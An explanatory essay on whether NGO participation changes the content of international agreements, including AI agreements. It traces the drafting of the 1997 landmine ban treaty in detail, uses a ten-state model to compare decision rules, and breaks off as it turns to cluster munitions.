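# Does civil society participation change the substance of international AI agreements?

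## What are civil society participation and treaty substance?

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Governments negotiate treaties, vote on them and carry them out. Civil society consists of organisations that are neither governments nor companies, such as campaign groups, professional bodies and research institutes. These organisations attend many treaty negotiations as observers, which means they can be present but cannot vote. They mostly appear there as non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

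Scholars of environmental and arms-control politics have argued for decades about whether the presence of NGOs changes what states agree to. The same question now applies to AI. States have issued joint declarations on AI and negotiated a binding convention through the Council of Europe. Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Whether NGOs affect an AI agreement depends on what an organisation without a vote can do in the negotiations and on what would count as a different treaty.

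### The life of a treaty

A document's title does little to establish whether it is a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, conventions, charters and protocols can all be treaties, while states often call a document a "declaration" because they do not intend to be bound by it.

A negotiation usually starts with a mandate, which is a decision by a body of states to open talks on a subject. The UN Environment Assembly adopted the mandate for a treaty on plastic pollution in Nairobi in 2022. The mandate sets the scope and sometimes the rules of attendance, so NGOs lobby hard at this stage, often just to get their subject onto the agenda. States may also use this stage to keep control of the process. When UN members prepared the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding 2024 text that covers AI among other things, the G77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries)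 insisted that states lead the process, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The bloc also wanted full and equal participation for all states, especially developing countries, which is a demand to include poorer governments rather than NGOs.

Somebody then has to write a first draft, which UN negotiators call a zero draft. *The Rule of Three* (Cowan, Tiller and Maes, 2024) follows the plastics treaty text through the third round of talks in November 2023. The secretariat of the UN Environment Programme had written the zero draft that summer, at the request of member states, from submissions by states and regional groups. Other organisations had also made submissions, which governments were free to borrow from.

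Negotiation largely consists of putting square brackets around disputed words and later removing them. A dispute may be over whether to write "shall", which creates an obligation, or "should", which does not. The plastics draft was 31 pages long going into the November session, and the papers from just two of the three working groups came out at more than 60. Observers can generally sit in the formal sessions, but much of the drafting happens in small informal groups. *Participation of Non-Governmental Organisations in International Environmental Governance* (Oberthür, Buck and colleagues, 2002) found that most institutions kept NGOs out of these groups and out of the bodies that dealt with money, compliance and disputes. NGO staff made up for this in the corridors, by briefing delegates they knew.

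Adoption fixes a treaty's text. Under the default rule in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every state that helped draw up the treaty must consent to its wording. An international conference can adopt a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many negotiations work by consensus, which means states adopt a text only if none of them objects. Delegates from 161 states came to the plastics session of November 2023. If all of those states had voted on a treaty under the two-thirds rule, 108 could have adopted it over the objections of the other 53, whereas under consensus a single objection could have blocked it.

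Outvoted states are not bound by the result, since each state still has to consent for itself. So a vote tends to allow a stricter text that fewer states join, while consensus tends to produce a milder one that more states accept. The voting rule can therefore change a treaty's content even when campaigners have no influence. Observers have no say in the decision under either rule. The two exceptions that Oberthür and colleagues found are special cases. Trade unions and employers vote inside national delegations at the International Labour Organization, and some national members of the International Organization for Standardization are private bodies.

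States sign and ratify a treaty after it is adopted. A state that signs a multilateral treaty usually declares an intention to join, and it becomes a party by ratifying. A state that joins late can accede instead, with the same legal effect. This process can take years. States adopted the agreement on marine life in the high seas on 19 June 2023. According to United Nations treaty records, it met its conditions for entry into force on 19 September 2025 and took effect on 17 January 2026. The University of Sydney's *Too many cooks spoil the treaty* (2026) notes that it needed 60 ratifications. Between adoption and entry into force, NGOs press ministers and legislators in national capitals to ratify, which they can do without observer accreditation.

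Parties then have to implement the treaty, usually by passing laws and reporting on them, and they meet periodically to review progress. NGOs sometimes have a large role at this stage. The International Union for Conservation of Nature ran the secretariat of the treaty on trade in endangered species until 1984, and the parties later asked TRAFFIC, an NGO network, to do some of the monitoring of that trade. More often, NGOs collect and publish their own data. Reviews can also lead to amendments, which require the consent of all parties unless the treaty sets another procedure.

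### Degrees of participation

The loosest form of participation is campaigning from outside. PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed a treaty to set up an international AI safety agency, without waiting for any state to open negotiations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists this proposal alongside two others from outside government, one by Tolga Bilge and one by Miotti and Wasil. Anyone can draft such a treaty, but it is hard to find a government that will put it forward for negotiation.

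The next form of participation is watching the negotiations. Since 1972, environmental groups have published a newsletter called ECO at major conferences to report on the talks and shame governments that delay them. Observers also inform delegates, who rely on NGO reports to learn what is happening in rooms other than their own.

Speaking is a further form of participation, and it is often limited. On the most contested clause of the plastics draft, which would limit the production of new plastic, Cowan and colleagues counted 52 interventions by states and five by observers, who had to wait until the end of the discussion. The right to submit text is separate from the right to speak, and the official website of that session did not accept written statements from NGOs. The committee that negotiated the UN disability convention was more open to written contributions. Its working group went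 through hundreds of pages of them, and the contributors included NGOs, according to a United Nations press release.

An NGO can also join a state's own delegation. The best-known case is the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development (FIELD), whose lawyers advised small island states in the climate talks and, as Oberthür and colleagues describe, frequently negotiated on their behalf. In 1994 FIELD drafted a protocol under which industrialised countries would cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Such arrangements help governments that are short of staff. Klöck and Castro (2022) use the attendance lists of the climate talks from 1995 to 2019 to examine when smaller and poorer countries add people from outside the state to their delegations. The work can be basic, and a law student who assisted Palau at the 2022 climate conference recalls, in the Earth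 Law Center's *Small Island Developing States at International Climate Conferences*, that the task was to attend negotiations and take notes. NGO staff who join a delegation may have to argue for positions that their organisation would not otherwise take.

Joint drafting is the most extensive form of participation. In 2003 the disability committee set up a working group to draft the text that states would then negotiate. Its members were 27 governments, 12 NGOs and one national human rights institution, according to the National Council on Disability's *Update on the UN Convention on the Rights of People with Disabilities* (2004). The United Nations mandate gave the group one session of ten working days. But the governments made clear that they would reopen many of the issues in the full committee, where only states could decide.

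Two kinds of participant do not fit the category of NGO. One is the International Committee of the Red Cross, although it is formally a private association under Swiss law. States have given it tasks in the Geneva Conventions, such as visiting prisoners of war, and it has held observer status in the UN General Assembly since 1990, which campaign groups lack. When it argues for a clause, it does so as a body that governments themselves appointed to look after the laws of war.

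Companies are the other group not counted here as civil society. Usage varies, and the UN accredits business associations as NGOs. But companies are often the parties whose conduct a treaty would restrict, and they have advantages that a campaign group cannot match. For the climate talks, Rietig's *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (2011) lists money, jobs and business's role in carrying out an agreement. The developers of frontier AI would be in much the same position. If they were counted as civil society, a clause weakened by industry lobbying would count as a success for civil society.

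### What would count as a different treaty

Ambition is how far a treaty requires its parties to depart from what they would otherwise do. The wording gives some evidence of this, such as whether the treaty says "shall" or "should", whether it sets a number and a date, and what it exempts. Cowan and colleagues count 153 uses of "shall" in the plastics zero draft as a baseline for measuring later versions. But a flat ban on something that no party does or plans to do has no ambition in this sense, however strict its wording. A change in ambition is therefore a stronger obligation relative to the parties' existing conduct, and identifying one requires some knowledge of what they were going to do anyway.

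Verification is how parties and others find out whether a treaty is being obeyed. Most environmental agreements rely on governments to report on themselves, and governments do not like to report their own failures. An observable change would be a clause that supplements self-reporting with inspections, a standing technical body, or a right for outsiders to submit evidence. Some verification happens without a clause, as when NGO data contradict a national report, so assessing a change requires looking at practice as well as text.

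Durability is the hardest of the three to observe early. A treaty is durable if its parties stay in it and still obey it when circumstances change. The evidence is whether they withdraw and how they act in a crisis or after a technical shift. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how the New START treaty between the United States and Russia struggled to deal with hypersonic weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention with advances in synthetic biology. Such difficulties are partly due to drafting, because every party can veto updates to a treaty unless negotiators include an easier amendment procedure.

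Breadth should be considered alongside these three because a gain in any of them may reduce it. Breadth depends on how many states join and how much of the regulated activity they account for. The number of ratifications measures only the first. A frontier AI treaty with a hundred parties but without the United States and China would cover little of the activity. Negotiators can increase breadth by offering benefits to states that join, such as access to technology, or by asking less of everyone.

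### Access, activity and influence

In December 2009, more than 30,000 people came to Copenhagen for the UN climate conference, about 20,000 of them from civil society. The conference was unusually open, measured by the number of badges issued or side events held. But heads of state set aside the extensive text that diplomats had spent months preparing, and according to Rietig, a small group of governments wrote the final accord on their own.

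Andresen and Gulbrandsen complain that research on NGOs has often mistaken access, activity or resources for evidence of influence. In *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) measure influence by how far an actor brings about results that would otherwise not have happened. They add that an NGO may have influence just by blocking something worse, and that an outcome may match an NGO's wishes because of what other actors did. For instance, campaigners' delight with the 1997 landmine treaty does not show that states would have written a weaker one without them.

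The same survey of NGOs, from 2011 and 2012, suggests that more access does not always mean more influence. In the UN's central bodies, about 71 per cent of respondents had some or many opportunities for access, and 45 per cent rated their own influence in the upper half of a ten-point scale. At the UN Environment Programme, 76 per cent had that much access, but only 25 per cent rated their influence that high. The NGOs, which included business associations, were rating themselves, and only 55 answered for the Environment Programme, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

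Even when an NGO participates very deeply, it can be unclear whether it changed a treaty's substance. On 14 January 2004, in the disability working group, an NGO called Rehabilitation International reported back on a small meeting about "reasonable accommodation", the duty to make adjustments for a disabled person. According to the daily record in Landmine Survivors Network's *UN Convention on the Rights of People with Disabilities* (2004), participants largely agreed on the core of the concept, and nobody objected to the elements as the European Union and the chair had framed them. The NGO was speaking for the group on a central clause, at the request of the group's coordinator, but the clause would quite possibly have come out the same way if a diplomat had reported back instead.

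The most widely used attempt to deal with this problem comes from the political scientists Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001) defines an NGO as having influence when it intentionally passes on information and this changes negotiators' behaviour. Rietig sets out the five indicators in the later version of the framework, from their book *NGO Diplomacy*. Three concern the process: how negotiators understand the issue, what is on the agenda, and what positions the key states take. The other two concern the outcome, one covering the agreement's procedural parts and the other its substantive parts. Influence is low if NGOs were active but affected none of these, medium if they shaped some of the process, and high if they shaped the process and the analyst can also link their participation to the outcome.

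This scale is an imperfect measure of influence on treaty substance. A treaty can score "medium" even if its text is exactly what it would have been without civil society participation. A "high" score could rest on a procedural clause, such as one admitting observers to future meetings, which might help verification later but does not make the treaty more ambitious.

### Three tests

One way to look for influence is to trace a clause through successive drafts. The analyst finds the earliest document in which an NGO proposed the wording, checks whether any state had proposed it before, and uses interviews to learn who persuaded whom. Done well, this gives the most direct evidence available, but it can still miss influence. Rietig found that academics had most influence on a government before it settled its national position, which is before there is any draft to compare. Wording that an NGO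 wrote may also enter the record under a state's name, as with the FIELD lawyers and the island states. A trace that stops too soon can also overstate influence. FIELD had asked for a 20 per cent cut by 2005, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 settled on roughly 5 per cent by 2012.

Comparing similar negotiations gives a better idea of what would have happened without NGO participation. Ideally, the two sets of talks differ in how far NGOs took part and in little else. *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001) applied its authors' framework to the desertification convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Comparison can also rule out explanations. The high seas agreement succeeded and the plastics talks collapsed again in August 2025, although both admitted NGOs in large numbers, so admission by itself cannot account for the difference.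 The University of Sydney piece instead focuses on the political economy of the states involved. However, no two negotiations differ in only one respect. Talks that welcome campaigners often also have a different voting rule and different participating states.

Statistical comparisons of many treaties can in principle separate these factors. A researcher codes each agreement for NGO access, voting rule, membership, and an outcome such as the strength of its monitoring, then estimates whether access still predicts the outcome when the other factors are held constant. The results depend heavily on the coding, because influence is much harder to count than access. Selection can also bias the estimate. Governments may admit NGOs on the subjects where they already intend to act, in which case greater access would accompany more ambitious agreements even if no NGO observer ever changed a delegate's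 mind.

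## What did campaigners change in the landmine treaty?

In May 1996, governments negotiating under a consensus rule agreed on a text that restricts anti-personnel mines. A second negotiation, which did not require consensus, produced a text banning them in September 1997. NGOs took part in both negotiations, but far more in the second, which diplomats and academics soon called a model for other campaigns. We can compare many clauses of the ban with what campaigners asked for, mainly because *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) documents the drafting. Maslen and Herby were both in the delegation of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) at the final conference, so their account probably covers the ICRC's proposals more fully than those of the campaign groups.

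### From Geneva to Ottawa

The 1996 text is an amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose review conferences decide by consensus. The parties met in Vienna in autumn 1995, could not agree on mines, and reached a compromise in Geneva on 3 May 1996. Naidoo and McMillin (1997), in *Towards Ottawa*, list the changes. The protocol now covers internal conflicts. It bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, and remotely delivered ones that do not destroy and deactivate themselves. It also requires whoever lays a minefield to clear or maintain it. But its new definition of an anti-personnel mine covers only those "primarily designed" to go off when a person touches them or comes near. Many mines serve two purposes, and critics feared that a state could call such a mine an anti-tank weapon and keep using it.

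One of these critics was the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition that a handful of NGOs launched in 1992. By mid-1997 it had more than 1,000 members in 54 countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. It wanted a total ban, which more than 40 governments already supported when the Geneva session ended. Its coordinator, Williams (1999), recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that the ICBL had called on these governments to form a bloc and met them several times in Geneva that spring. At the third meeting, Canada offered to host a conference for them.

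Fifty states took part fully in that conference, in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and 24 more observed. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by asking all governments to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Most of the NGOs were as stunned as the government officials, according to the political scientist Maxwell Cameron, quoted in Collins (1998), *The Ottawa Process*. Cameron sees little evidence that NGO pressure led to the announcement. The decision to set a deadline of about a year and negotiate outside the existing consensus forums therefore seems to have been Canada's own.

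### Who wrote the text

Austrian diplomats wrote the text. They sent out a first draft through their embassies in November 1996, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, a history on the treaty's website, and revised it in March and May 1997. Maslen and Herby see the CCW talks and the 1992 Chemical Weapons Convention as obvious models for the first draft. Under this draft, parties would give up developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel mines. They would have one year to destroy their stocks and five to clear mines already in the ground. They could make no reservations, which are declarations exempting a state from part of a treaty. The definition of an anti-personnel mine still contained the word "primarily". Peace Magazine credits NGOs and agencies with "input" at this stage, but Maslen and Herby do not trace any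 clause of the first draft to them.

*The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998) reports that the ICBL also wrote a complete treaty, dated January 1997, and circulated it to governments. Austria had written its first draft about two months earlier, so that draft cannot have been copied from the ICBL's. But NGOs had put a ban into treaty language before Austria did, when lawyers at Human Rights Watch drafted an alternative protocol in May 1994. The ICBL treaty's title is nearly the same as the one Austria used from March 1997 onwards, but both follow the title of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the similarity doesn't show that Austria borrowed from the ICBL.

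The ICBL's demands were also close to Austria's draft. In February 1997, the campaign called for a comprehensive ban, rapid destruction of stocks, a duty to destroy mines in the ground, and detailed reports on stockpiles and minefields. Austria's first draft already provided for all of this. The two clearly disagreed about the word "primarily", but they agreed on much of the rest from the start, which makes it hard to show that the campaign changed the text.

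Between drafts, Austria consulted a core group, the small set of willing governments that steered the negotiation. The convention's website names ten of them, including Canada, Mexico, Norway and South Africa. They received a text on 28 April 1997 and sent back revisions, and a third draft was ready by 14 May. Governments negotiated that draft in Oslo in September.

### Who was in the room

Accounts differ on whether the ICBL took part in the first meeting on the draft treaty, which 111 governments attended in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997. Walkling's (1997) report for Arms Control Today, *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines*, called it a "closed door" meeting. An ICRC press release from two days before the meeting, reproduced in Maresca's (2009) *Expert Meeting on the Convention for the Prohibition of Antipersonnel Mines*, lists governments, the ICRC and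 the United Nations as participants, but not the ICBL. But the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention website lists the ICBL among the bodies that Austria invited, and Maslen and Herby describe the campaign arguing at the meeting for a change to the definition.

So the ICBL was almost certainly at the Vienna meeting, and "closed door" probably means that the press and public were not admitted. The ICBL may still have missed some sessions. Cameron mentions that NGOs had to sit in the hallways during certain expert meetings, which annoyed them because they thought they knew more about mines than many of the delegates. Maresca describes the Vienna meeting as a general discussion at which governments were not meant to propose or negotiate wording, so attending was useful for lobbying but gave no one a direct role in drafting the treaty.

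Campaigners' access was easier to establish after that. *Verification Issue Cleaves Landmine Ban Supporters* (Velin, 1997) reports that the ICBL attended the April meeting on verification that Germany hosted near Bonn. In June, 125 NGO representatives from 45 countries, including 13 landmine survivors, attended the Brussels meeting, according to campaign press releases reposted in *US Campaign to Ban Landmines reports from Brussels* (Winkel, 1997). The ICBL addressed the opening session and asked for a treaty with "No exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes." By the end of the meeting, 97 governments had signed a declaration that sent the third Austrian draft on to Oslo.

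The Oslo conference ran from 1 to 18 September 1997. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) counts 90 states as full participants and 32 as observers. The ICBL was also an official observer. It could speak, but only full participants could propose text, and they tabled at least 57 amendments. Observers therefore needed a government to propose their ideas. On one provision, the ICRC suggested wording after consulting the ICBL, but no government formally proposed it.

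Some NGO staff avoided this by joining government delegations. Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each included an NGO representative, and Velin believes other states did too. Some of these representatives negotiated the article on assistance to affected countries and victims for their governments. This was extremely unusual in arms control, although Australia had included an NGO representative in its delegation to the CCW talks in 1995.

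### Six clauses and who won them

The campaigners' clearest win was the removal of "primarily". In Vienna the ICBL and the ICRC strongly urged Austria to delete it, while governments were about evenly split. Over the following weeks more governments came to support the deletion, particularly those most active in the process, and Austria took the word out of its March draft. Sweden and the United Kingdom had doubts in Brussels, because the new treaty would no longer match the CCW protocol, but the word stayed out. This sequence is broadly consistent with successful lobbying, but it does not separate the ICBL's influence from that of the ICRC, which made the same request and is not a campaign group. Even some of the governments that wanted to keep the old wording admitted that it was ambiguous, so they may not have needed much persuading.

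The same March draft weakened this win by introducing an exemption, although the campaign had asked for no exceptions. Many anti-vehicle mines have an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off when someone tampers with it. Austria exempted these mines in words that mirrored a statement by Germany and more than 20 other delegations at the adoption of the CCW protocol. In Oslo, the United Kingdom proposed that the term "anti-handling device" also cover devices that react when someone tries to "otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine, and the conference agreed. A number of governments argued that a mine sensitive enough to go off at a mere touch should still be banned as an anti-personnel mine. That reading protects passers-by, but each government interprets the clause for itself.

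The ICBL failed to get a numerical limit on the mines states may keep for training. Every draft let states keep some mines to teach people how to find and clear them. Italy asked for a specific limit in Brussels, and the ICBL objected strenuously in Oslo when the article contained no number, but the final wording allows "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Several governments said at the adoption that one or two thousand would be enough, and nobody contested this. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* lists how many mines eleven governments then said they would keep. Austria chose 58, Norway 50 and Hungary none, but six of the eleven chose more than 2,000, and Italy and Spain each planned to keep 10,000, so a number in the treaty would have made a practical difference.

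The deadline for destroying stockpiles also changed against the campaign's wishes, from one year in the first draft to three in the second and four in the final text. Poland, Brazil, Spain, Italy, Chile, Ecuador and Croatia were among those that pushed for more time. For clearing mines in the ground, Austria's first draft gave states five years, with a possible two more, but governments pointed out in Vienna that heavily mined countries might need decades. The second draft set ten years for marked-off minefields and no deadline for mines elsewhere. The ICRC then proposed keeping the ten years but letting states apply for extensions, and the Oslo conference adopted this for all mined areas. The United Kingdom, thinking of the Falkland Islands, had wanted an exception for land of little economic value but did not get it. The final clearance deadline is longer than the first draft's, but a country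 like Angola could join without expecting to be in breach.

Campaigners did not originate the ban on reservations, although it matches the ICBL's slogan exactly. Austria put it in the first draft, following the Chemical Weapons Convention, before the ICBL circulated its own draft treaty. In Oslo, several states tried to delete the article or suspend it in wartime, but it survived unchanged, and campaigners may have helped to defend it. The ICBL also failed to get a rule expressly binding rebel groups as well as governments, which Colombia had hoped for too. The first draft had an article on scope that might have included such a rule, but Austria removed it after the Vienna meeting because participants had mostly treated it as superfluous.

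NGOs probably influenced the wording on help for mine victims more than any other part of the treaty. Neither the three Austrian drafts nor the Brussels declaration mentioned such help. The ICRC, commenting on the third draft, asked for a provision on it. The ICBL then proposed that the provision cover survivors' social and economic reintegration as well as their medical care, and the conference accepted this. NGO representatives also negotiated for their governments on the article containing the provision. According to the convention's website, the treaty was the first multilateral arms control agreement to address the needs of a weapon's victims.

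The obligation is fairly soft, however, because it applies to each state "in a position to do so", which leaves a lot to the state's own judgement. The ICRC had also proposed a duty to assist victims in Article 1, next to the core prohibitions, but governments rejected this.

Williams claims that the Oslo negotiations strengthened the draft treaty. They did strengthen it on victim assistance and the clearance of scattered mines, but they weakened it by giving states an extra year to destroy their stockpiles. The final treaty is stricter than Austria's first draft about what counts as a mine, but it gives states more time to get rid of them. Governments also replaced the first draft's intrusive inspections with a milder compliance procedure.

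### What the United States wanted

The United States attended the Vienna meeting only as an observer. On 18 August 1997, it announced that it would take full part in the Oslo conference, which opened two weeks later. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) describes the US position as a package of five linked demands: an exception for Korea, a later date for the treaty to take effect, a changed definition of an anti-personnel mine, more intensive verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency.

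Delegations argued most over the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The American arsenal included air-dropped packs that scattered anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines that self-destructed after a while. According to Naidoo and McMillin, Washington wanted to exempt a million of these anti-personnel mines. One proposal would have redefined an anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine as an anti-handling device, which would have made it legal. A negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". A proposal concerning Korea would have exempted activities in support of a United Nations command wherever such a command had concluded an armistice. Other delegations discussed it at great length and then rejected it.

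Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of these demands. But the rules allowed adoption by a two-thirds majority, and the African states, which made up about a third of the full participants, opposed any exception. With 90 states voting, 31 could have blocked an amendment. Delegates also reasoned that China and Russia would not sign an unambiguous ban in any case, so weakening the text would bring in at most one large power. The conference considered a general transition period during which any state could defer its obligations, but the United States did not think the proposed version was enough for it to join early, and the idea went no further.

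Campaigners mattered most in their dealings with Canada. Axworthy had talked publicly about "transitional measures" for Korea, and during the conference the Canadian prime minister telephoned President Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The ICBL denounced this. Valerie Warmington chaired Mines Action Canada, the national coalition of NGOs, and was also on the Canadian government delegation. When Canada supported giving the Americans more time, she alerted the coalition, which issued a press release accusing its own government of selling out. The ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* records that the conference suspended its work for 24 hours on 16 September at the request of the United States. The Americans then withdrew their proposals, and the conference agreed on the text the next day.

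The campaign may have stopped a Canadian compromise, but even without the campaign's opposition, the compromise would have needed a two-thirds majority. African governments had strong reasons of their own to refuse it, since several of them were dealing with some of the world's worst minefields. NGOs had also lobbied those governments. In February 1997, nearly 400 delegates to an NGO conference in Mozambique called for a ban that year, and Swaziland and Malawi immediately endorsed the call, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Landmines* (1997). But Williams was disappointed that Angola and Zimbabwe did not take a stronger stance there, which suggests that the African bloc was not simply following the campaign.

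The ICBL's allies in Washington had openly put ambition ahead of breadth. In June the US Campaign to Ban Landmines said that it would rather see the United States stay outside the treaty than help to write one full of loopholes.

### Two texts on the same weapon

The table sets the final treaty against the CCW protocol, with Austria's first draft in between.

| Subject | CCW protocol, May 1996 | First Austrian draft, November 1996 | Treaty, September 1997 |
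|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Primarily designed" to be set off by a person | Same as the protocol | "Designed" to be set off by a person; anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices exempt |
| Use | Restrictions, and a ban on two types | Total ban | Total ban |
| Production and stockpiling | No ban | Ban; one year to destroy stocks, plus a possible one-year deferral | Ban; four years to destroy stocks |
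| Transfer | Ban on the same two types | Total ban | Ban, except for training or destruction |
| Clearance | Duty on whoever laid the mines to clear or maintain minefields | Five years, plus a possible two | Ten years, with renewable extensions |
| Help for victims | None | None | Duty on states "in a position to do so" |
| Anti-vehicle mines | Restrictions | Not covered | Not covered |

The 1997 treaty is far stricter on anti-personnel mines than the protocol in nearly every row, though the protocol also regulates anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not. Most of the difference is between the first and second columns, and Austria made those changes within weeks of the Ottawa conference. The changes between the second and third columns, made while campaigners were lobbying on an actual text, are smaller, and some tighten the rules while others loosen them.

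The two negotiations differed in many ways besides the role of NGOs. The CCW talks needed consensus, and China, Russia and India were central to them. None of the three was a full participant in Oslo, where states could vote only if they had endorsed the Brussels declaration, which meant accepting a comprehensive ban before the negotiation began. The CCW delegates started from an old protocol that regulated how mines were used, while the Oslo delegates started from a draft that prohibited them. Some NGOs also took part in the CCW talks. Mines Action Canada attended the 1996 session and afterwards complained that the rituals of diplomacy had blocked any real progress.

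The stricter text required more change from some parties than from others. Austria banned anti-personnel mines on its own after the CCW review, and South Africa did so in February 1997. For these governments, signing the treaty mostly confirmed what they had already decided. The treaty required more of governments that still held large stocks or were still laying mines, including some of its supporters.

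### The argument over credit

Rutherford gives NGOs most of the credit for the treaty because they put landmines on the agenda. He does not examine their effect on its contents. In his account, NGOs first drew government and public attention to mines, mostly by telling the stories of people who had lost limbs to them. They then got officials, who had treated mines as a military matter, to ask whether the weapon's limited usefulness could justify the harm to civilians. As late as 1994, all states regarded mines as legal. Belgium passed the first comprehensive national ban in March 1995, and by December 1997 more than 120 governments had signed the treaty. Rutherford argues that a theory based on states' strategic interests can explain who signed but not how a ban came up for discussion.

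Richard Price makes a related argument in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). As Rutherford summarises it, campaigners made mines illegitimate by moving authority over the issue away from states. They also tied the ban to principles that governments had already accepted.

Events in Canada give this argument some support. In the mid-1990s the defence ministry opposed a ban and the foreign ministry was divided. André Ouellet, the foreign minister before Axworthy, then remarked that his "personal view" was that all countries should ban mines. Robert Lawson, a desk officer in his ministry, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, which flooded the minister's office with messages congratulating him on Canada's new policy. In January 1996 Canada announced a moratorium on producing, transferring and using mines. This is good evidence that NGOs influenced a government's position before any treaty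 draft existed. It also shows that an official inside the ministry was using the NGOs, with their willing cooperation.

Others put more weight on governments. Cameron sees the announcement in Ottawa as one of the few moments when an official was ahead of the NGOs. Maslen and Herby single out the chair of the Oslo conference, the South African ambassador Jakob Selebi, for pushing the talks to finish early. Collins also reviews sceptics such as Marshall Beier and Ann Denholm Crosby, who argue that states signed because they doubted the military value of mines, and that states that still wanted mines stayed out. Even Williams says that without committed governments the treaty would have remained a utopian dream.

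Cameron also writes that NGOs "could claim to have drafted the treaty" because they had talked through every word of it. The drafting history does not support this claim if it means that NGOs wrote the text. Austria wrote it and the core group revised it. The only changes that can be traced to the ICBL are a deleted word, which the ICRC also pressed for, and a broader duty to help survivors. The preamble acknowledges the ICBL by name, but this does not show that the ICBL wrote any of the treaty.

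The stronger claim for the NGOs is that they helped make governments want a ban at all, which allowed Austria's first draft to be as strict as it was. This claim is also harder to test, because it rests largely on timing and participants' recollections. Other things changed in the same years. Williams points to the end of the Cold War, which made room for questions other than nuclear weapons. Mark Gwozdecky, a Canadian diplomat central to the negotiations, said the arms control agenda was bare at the time, so little distracted negotiators from the NGOs' call for a ban.

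## Was it the campaigners, or the absence of unwilling states?

*Walking Together or Divided Agenda?* (Brem and Rutherford, 2001) identifies majority voting and the welcome for NGOs as the main features that set the Ottawa process apart. The organisers also took care to prevent opponents of a ban from sabotaging the talks. John English, an adviser to the Canadian foreign minister, described this as "self-selection": organisers circulated a declaration in advance, and states that would not sign it could attend only as observers. Several later treaties that NGOs count among their successes also combined majority voting with a welcome for NGOs, so a strict text alone does not show which of the two mattered.

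### Ten states and three decision rules

An invented example helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose ten states are negotiating how strictly to regulate something, on a scale from 0 to 100. The most reluctant state will accept any text up to 10, the next any text up to 20, and so on up to 100. The negotiators adopt the strictest text that their decision rule allows.

If all ten must agree, the result is 10, because the most reluctant state vetoes anything higher. If seven of the ten are enough, the result is 40, because seven states would accept 40 but only six would accept anything stricter. If the five most willing states negotiate alone and all five must agree, the result is 60. No government has changed its mind in any of these cases.

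Suppose that a campaign raises every state's limit by 10. The three results become 20, 50 and 70. The campaign adds 10 under each rule, whereas replacing consensus with a seven-state majority adds 30 and replacing it with the group of five adds 50. The gap between a consensus text without a campaign (10) and a group-of-five text with one (70) is 60, and the campaign accounts for only 10 of it.

| Who must agree | No campaign | Campaign moves all ten | Campaign moves all but the most reluctant | States that join |
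|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten states | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Any seven of the ten | 40 | 50 | 50 | 7 |
| The five most willing, alone | 60 | 70 | 70 | 5 |

The fourth column shows what happens if the most reluctant state does not move, perhaps because campaign groups cannot operate there. The consensus text stays at 10, even though campaigners have persuaded nine of the ten governments. Under the seven-state rule, they could have raised the text from 40 to 50 by persuading only the government whose limit was 40. So the effect of a campaign depends on the rule, and a weak consensus text is poor evidence that campaigners persuaded nobody.

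Fewer states join the stricter texts. All ten join at a strictness of 10, seven at 40 and five at 60. A crude way to compare the texts is to multiply each one's strictness by the share of the regulated activity it covers. If each state accounts for a tenth of the activity, the consensus text scores 10, the seven-state text 28 and the five-state text 30. But if the three most reluctant states account for 90 per cent of the activity, the seven-state text scores only 4. The seven-state text beats consensus only if its parties account for more than a quarter of the activity, and the five-state text only if its parties account for more than a sixth.

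The example leaves out at least two things. First, states' limits can change. A reluctant state may accept more if it fears that the others will write a treaty without it, and a willing state may accept less if its rivals stay outside the treaty. Second, campaigners may help bring about the change of forum. The ICBL urged governments that wanted a ban not to let opposing states dictate its terms. If the campaign is why five states left the negotiations, it also deserves some credit for the jump from 10 to 60.

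### Cluster munitions in two forums

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and many fail to go off at first and later kill civilians. In 2007 and 2008 governments discussed these weapons both in the CCW, which has a consensus rule, and in the Oslo process, which Norway's foreign minister launched in November 2006 out of frustration with the CCW. A core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru steered the Oslo process in partnership with an NGO alliance, the Cluster Munition Coalition. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed away from the process.

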